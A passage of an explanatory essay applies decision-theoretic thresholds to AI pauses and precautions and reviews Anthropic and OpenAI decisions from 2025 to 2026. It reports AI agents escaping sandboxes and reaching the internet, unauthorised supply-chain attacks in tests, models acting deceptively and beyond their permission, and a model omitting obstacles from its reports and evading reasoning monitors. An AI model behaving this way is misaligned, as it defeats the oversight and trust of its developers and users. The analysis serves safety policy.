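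**Conflict over enforcement.** Countries might sign an agreement and then cheat, or accuse one another of cheating, and the dispute could turn into a war. Enforcement might also require powerful surveillance that pushes the world towards totalitarian rule. These possibilities raise *s*.

**Sudden catch-up.** If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers could make a very large jump in capability when it ends, and people would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. In an extreme case, a pause might last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, where nobody could control them. Governments could prevent this by also restricting hardware and research, but that would require more intrusive enforcement.

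A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept another when one is needed. Warnings followed by neither a pause nor a disaster may discredit the people who gave them. Both are forms of the cry-wolf effect, which lowers the effective cost ratio.

A short pause might also become permanent. Bostrom compares repeatedly postponing AI to standing beside cold water and always finding a reason not to get in just yet. If the pause never ended, K would include everything AI would have brought, which on Bostrom's figures could be centuries of life for each person.

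He also mentions that calling for a pause might help even if no pause follows. Governments might spend more on safety research, since that is easier to agree to than a pause, and might prepare more seriously for advanced AI.

The table shows how much the design of a pause matters when L is very large. All of the values for *e* and *s* are invented.

| Type of pause | Danger removed (*e*) | New chance of disaster (*s*) | Threshold |
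|---|---|---|---|
| An agreement that every major developer keeps | 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| An agreement that some countries break in secret | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| A halt in one country | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| A halt that moves work to more dangerous developers | 0 or less | Any | Never act |

The AI researchers' median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment is above the thresholds for both agreements and equal to the threshold for a halt in a single country. The AI experts' 3% meets only the threshold for an agreement that everyone keeps, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below the thresholds for all three pauses.

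### Would an international agreement avoid these problems?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a worldwide treaty that, as Bostrom describes it, would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Such a broad ban would answer some of the objections, because the work has nowhere to move if every country takes part, and limits on hardware and algorithms reduce the danger of a sudden catch-up. The treaty would have no end date, although Bostrom thinks Yudkowsky and Soares want people to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

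A ban this broad also needs the strictest enforcement, so its value of *s* may be the highest. Whether that rules it out depends on how dangerous AI is. When L is very large, a precaution is worthwhile if *s* is below *e* × q. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. If q is 95% and the ban would halve the danger, they should accept up to a 47.5% chance that it causes an equally large disaster. For someone who puts q at 3%, the limit is 1.5%, and for someone who puts it at 0.38%, it is 0.19%. People who agree about the risk of war may still disagree about the ban.

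Bostrom sees a different weakness in a tightly enforced ban on AI development. It might become permanent even if it turned out to be a mistake, because development could not continue anywhere. Under a loosely enforced ban, only the least cooperative states and secret programmes would keep developing AI.

He thinks a government moratorium in a single country carries more risk of militarisation and of leaders using AI to seize power. The leading developer could avoid most of these problems by pausing on its own, since that requires no enforcement, but the pause would last only until a competitor caught up.

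Bostrom suggests a limited agreement for the case where the United States and China are level. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could check that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would remove less danger than a ban but would probably also create less. If it removes 10% of the danger and has a 0.05% chance of causing a disaster, its threshold is 0.5%, half that of the full agreement in the table. The limited agreement gives the lowest total risk when q is between 0.5% and about 1.1%, and the full agreement is better above that.

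### Other dangers during a delay

A pause also extends the time humanity faces other dangers without help from advanced AI. Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Binder's model of AI deployment shows how much these dangers should shorten a delay.

In the model, background risk is the chance each year that something other than AI destroys humanity, and transition risk is the one-off chance that deploying superintelligence does so. A successful deployment ends the background risk. If λ is the yearly background risk and γ is the rate at which research reduces the transition risk, the best time to deploy is when the transition risk has fallen to λ/(λ + γ).

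If the background risk is 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the transition risk each year, people should deploy when the transition risk falls to about 1%. The extended rule gives the same threshold for a one-year delay, because the delay adds a 0.1% chance of disaster and removes 10% of the transition risk, and 0.1%/10% is 1%.

The result is sensitive to both rates:

| Background risk per year | Transition risk removed per year | Deploy when transition risk falls to about |
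|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |

AI itself may increase the background risk. Bostrom notes that systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or provoke a major war, which is a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. But if safe AI could remove only half of the background risk, the 1% in the top row would fall to about 0.5%.

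In Binder's model, the background risk never ends on its own, so humanity would eventually go extinct without AI. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years. Deploying AI at some point is therefore always better in the model than never deploying it, no matter how dangerous it is. That conclusion would not hold if people could reduce the other dangers towards zero without superintelligence.

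In the same model, a government that puts its own survival first and sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction should deploy once the transition risk falls to about 9%, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 1%. Binder warns that sharing safety research can backfire as a result. Suppose the transition risk is 20%, so that nobody wants to deploy, and a new safety technique cuts it to 8%. The government now deploys, and humanity faces an 8% risk that it would otherwise have postponed.

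### Several catastrophes at once

Even when each precaution is safe, a government that faces several possible catastrophes can't judge them one at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with an example of two disasters that are certain to happen on the same future date unless society prevents them.

Each disaster would halve consumption, so both together would leave a quarter of it. Preventing one disaster costs 35% of consumption, both today and on the future date. With a risk aversion index of 2, welfare in each period is minus 1 divided by consumption.

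| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society should prevent exactly one of the two disasters. It would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either one while still expecting the other, which is more than the 35% cost. But paying for one precaution leaves people poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. They would then give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the other disaster, less than the 35% cost.

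Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. In an example with three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find that if society could prevent only one, it should choose the one whose benefit of prevention exceeds its cost by the most. Preventing all three would be better than preventing only that one, but the best policy is to accept that one and prevent the other two. These results arise only when the precautions are very expensive or very numerous. If preventing each disaster in the two-disaster example cost 1% of consumption, society should prevent both.

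People will pay more to prevent one disaster when they also face another, because consumption is more valuable when there is less of it. If there were only one disaster, they would give up 33% of consumption to prevent it instead of 40%. For extinction risks, the effect is reversed. If something else has a 20% chance of ending humanity, removing a separate 5% risk from AI raises the chance of survival by four percentage points, not five. A precaution against AI is then worth about a fifth less, unless it also reduces the other danger.

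## What have AI developers done when they could not rule out danger?

Several times since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have had to decide what to do with a new model without knowing whether it was dangerous. The panel in the earlier examples could only restrict a model or release it. A developer can also take less drastic steps, such as testing the model further, adding filters that block dangerous requests, limiting who may use the model, or pausing work on it.

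### Cheap steps first

When a measure creates no danger of its own, *s* is 0, and the threshold in the extended rule becomes the measure's cost divided by the part of the loss it would prevent:

**K/(eL)**

A cheap measure is therefore worth taking at a much lower probability of disaster than an expensive one. A developer that has already taken one measure should judge the next by its extra cost and the extra danger it removes. The table uses invented costs and assumes a disaster that kills a million people, a loss of $10 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million.

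| Measure | Cost | Danger removed | Worth taking alone above | Worth adding to the row above it at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing and repairs | $10 million | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | – |
| Filters | $100 million | 60% | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Limited access | $500 million | 80% | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| A pause to build safeguards | $5 billion | 90% | 1 in 1,800 | 0.45% |
| A permanent ban on the model | $100 billion | 99% | 1% | 11% |

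With the panel's original test, the probability of danger is about 0.11% after a clean result and 8.3% after a warning. The panel should limit access after a clean result and pause after a warning. If a ban were its only option, it should ban the model after a warning. But a pause already removes nine tenths of the danger, and a ban would cost another $95 billion to remove only a little more, which is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 11%.

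If a ban were the only option, the panel would ban even a model that passed its test when the disaster would kill more than about 9 million people. With less drastic steps also available, that threshold rises to about 94 million. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, adding a ban to a pause is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above about 1 in 76,000.

### Biological weapons

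Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels that get stricter as models become more dangerous. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under level 2.

Claude Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at guiding novices towards making a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that its modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise a virus like the one that causes Covid-19. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was not sure the model was risky, but it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

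The level 3 rules cover misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic restricted outbound network traffic to make theft harder. Since Anthropic still released the model, a false alarm would mean only that it had added unnecessary safeguards and blocked some harmless requests.

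In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with a browser and other tools. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, a "High" rating in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but gave it the rating as a precaution.

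AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* noted that OpenAI's agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, so the company may have become more cautious without learning much that was new. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards, which included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review.

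*Risky Business*, from the security organisation the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the decision as a model for other developers. The critique *ChatGPT Agent* was less favourable, arguing that OpenAI's standard for securing such a model was vague and that outsiders could hardly check whether the company had met it.

OpenAI never established whether ChatGPT agent could help a novice, but it kept the precaution in place. It justified a High rating for GPT-5 in almost the same words, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models this way. In November 2026, 16 months after the first precaution, OpenAI went further and determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold. That finding concerns a later model, so it doesn't show that the first alarm was justified.

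### Cyberattacks

OpenAI rated an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High for cybersecurity but expected its models to reach that threshold soon. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model for cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote less carefully that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026).

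The measures were safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced abilities and action against users who abused the model. They seem to have had little effect on the launch. The Decoder reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model at once, while developers who wanted to build it into their own software had to wait.

The next warning concerned the top rating, "Critical", which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

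OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed its own model over cyber risk.

OpenAI was already dealing with a separate failure that did not involve Astra. In July, AI agents taking one of its cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer, until 28 August.

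OpenAI also applied the "cannot rule out" standard to individual alerts. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, each false alarm interrupts only one piece of work.

### What OpenAI learned about Astra

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected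 browser and ran commands on the computer.

The August warning about Astra's abilities was therefore correct. The danger also depends on whether the model would use those abilities without permission and whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop it or a malicious user. OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. At first, it let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber abilities, and it planned to widen access for defenders later.

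Evidence about Astra's behaviour was mixed. In an OpenAI test with tempting targets outside the assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But in simulated software projects run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that the institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation.

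Both results can be accurate because the tests offered different incentives to misbehave. Together they show that OpenAI's clean result was weaker evidence of safety than it looked.

### A model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after observing problems directly in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in these tests and sometimes acted beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done.

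OpenAI reportedly cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision Jain described as a trade-off. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but the same persistence could lead it to use outside tools without asking. OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, planned to find the cause and train the behaviour out.

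Users waited nearly two months for a replacement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. The blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's test results for it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. However, it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

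The delay didn't remove the whole problem. OpenAI released a model with weaknesses in honest reporting, which was one of the faults that had led it to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. It has not published a common scale that would let outsiders compare the two models.

### What the precautions cost

OpenAI reported that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not say how much. It did estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A developer that spends $1 billion a year running those models would therefore spend another $200 million a year on monitoring. If monitoring halved the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, it would be worth the cost whenever the chance without monitoring was above 1 in 25,000.

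Users bear part of the burden of false alarms. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks unrelated to security. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in a test of attempts to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it did not report how often Astra wrongly refused harmless requests.

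The missing false-refusal rate matters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the model refuses 91.5% of those and 1% of the rest. It then refuses about 109 harmless requests for every harmful one. If a missed catastrophe were a million times worse than a false alarm, this would be well worth it, unless some of the refused users were defenders trying to repair a flaw before an attacker found it. Refusing them adds to the danger, so it is a risk of the precaution itself and doesn't become negligible as the stakes rise. OpenAI's plan to give defenders wider access addresses this.

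Pausing can also show whether an alarm was justified. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which should have been offline, reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The August rule allowed 30 minutes for the most serious alerts.

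OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and stopped all other use of them that involved tools. During the pause, it had its own AI agents look for ways out of the training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. Some agents escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet.

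OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Finding so many real faults was well worth the delay, though the company might have found some of them without stopping.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its explanation, which Axios quotes in part, concerned a developer that pauses to build safeguards while others continue. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

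The threshold rule partly supports this change, since a pause can do more harm than good if it sends work to less careful rivals. But Bostrom estimates that leads are only a few months, so the new condition may rarely apply, and the company itself decides whether its lead is significant.

Critics had already complained that Anthropic was weakening its commitments. In its first policy in 2023, the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected in 2025 that Anthropic had put Opus 4 under level 3 without publishing that definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed level 4 protections, but this is hard to check without a public definition of level 4.

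OpenAI's pauses that summer showed that the newsletter Transformer's headline on the February change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was premature. That August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This matches the reasoning in the table of measures, where less drastic steps can remove enough danger to make a pause unnecessary. It holds only if the safeguards work as well as the company expects.

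### Calls for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

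Enough evidence and support would lift the prohibition. The companies' policies let a developer continue once it judges its safeguards good enough, whereas the statement would stop everyone until most experts agreed.

The difference comes partly from the size of the loss, since the signatories fear extinction among other harms. If each life is valued at $10 million, removing a 0.38% risk of extinction, the superforecasters' median estimate, would be worth nearly three years of world output. Removing a 3% risk, the AI experts' median, would be worth about 22 years. The ban might cost more than that if consensus took decades, since it would also delay any cures and growth that safe superintelligence could bring.

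Consensus is a hard condition to meet when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI. The statement doesn't specify how many experts must agree or how small they must agree the risk is, so it leaves the threshold as open as the companies do.

A narrower ban might be easier to apply. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and invited Altman to join the request if he was serious about slowing down. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI had itself argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI called that standard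 a goal and admitted that AI developers would find it hard to be as rigorous as those industries.

### Is "cannot rule out" a threshold?

Taken literally, the phrase sets the threshold at zero, as Mathews did for swine flu, because no test can rule out a danger completely.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't apply the "cannot rule out" standard literally, or every model would have the highest rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High and GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under AI Safety Level 2. The companies must have considered a danger ruled out below some probability, but they haven't published that probability.

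This vagueness does little harm when a measure has little downside. In the table, filters are worth adding to extra testing at any probability above about 1 in 56,000, so a developer can install them without knowing whether the danger is 0.1% or 5%. That difference matters for a pause, which is worth adding only above 0.45%. "Cannot rule out" describes both probabilities, so a developer can't use it to choose between filters and a pause.

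The phrase also doesn't help developers decide when to end a precaution. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra because its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and kept training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company didn't explain what those improvements would be. OpenAI avoids stating a threshold where a number would limit what it can do.

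A company that writes its own safety policy can also change it when a model reaches the limit. OpenAI began rewriting its framework within two weeks of announcing that Astra might be Critical. It had reason to, because most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The changes it described added safeguards. Anthropic's February revision, by contrast, removed a commitment.

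Outside checks are still limited. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would work as embedded assessors, having heard Altman promise such evaluators "employee-like access" in September. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

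Until developers publish their thresholds, outsiders can only infer them from decisions, as with the mammogram readers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after a pause instead of abandoning it. At the table's invented costs, that decision makes sense only if the chance of disaster before any safeguards was below about 11% for a disaster that would kill a million people, or about 1 in 76,000 for one that would kill everyone.
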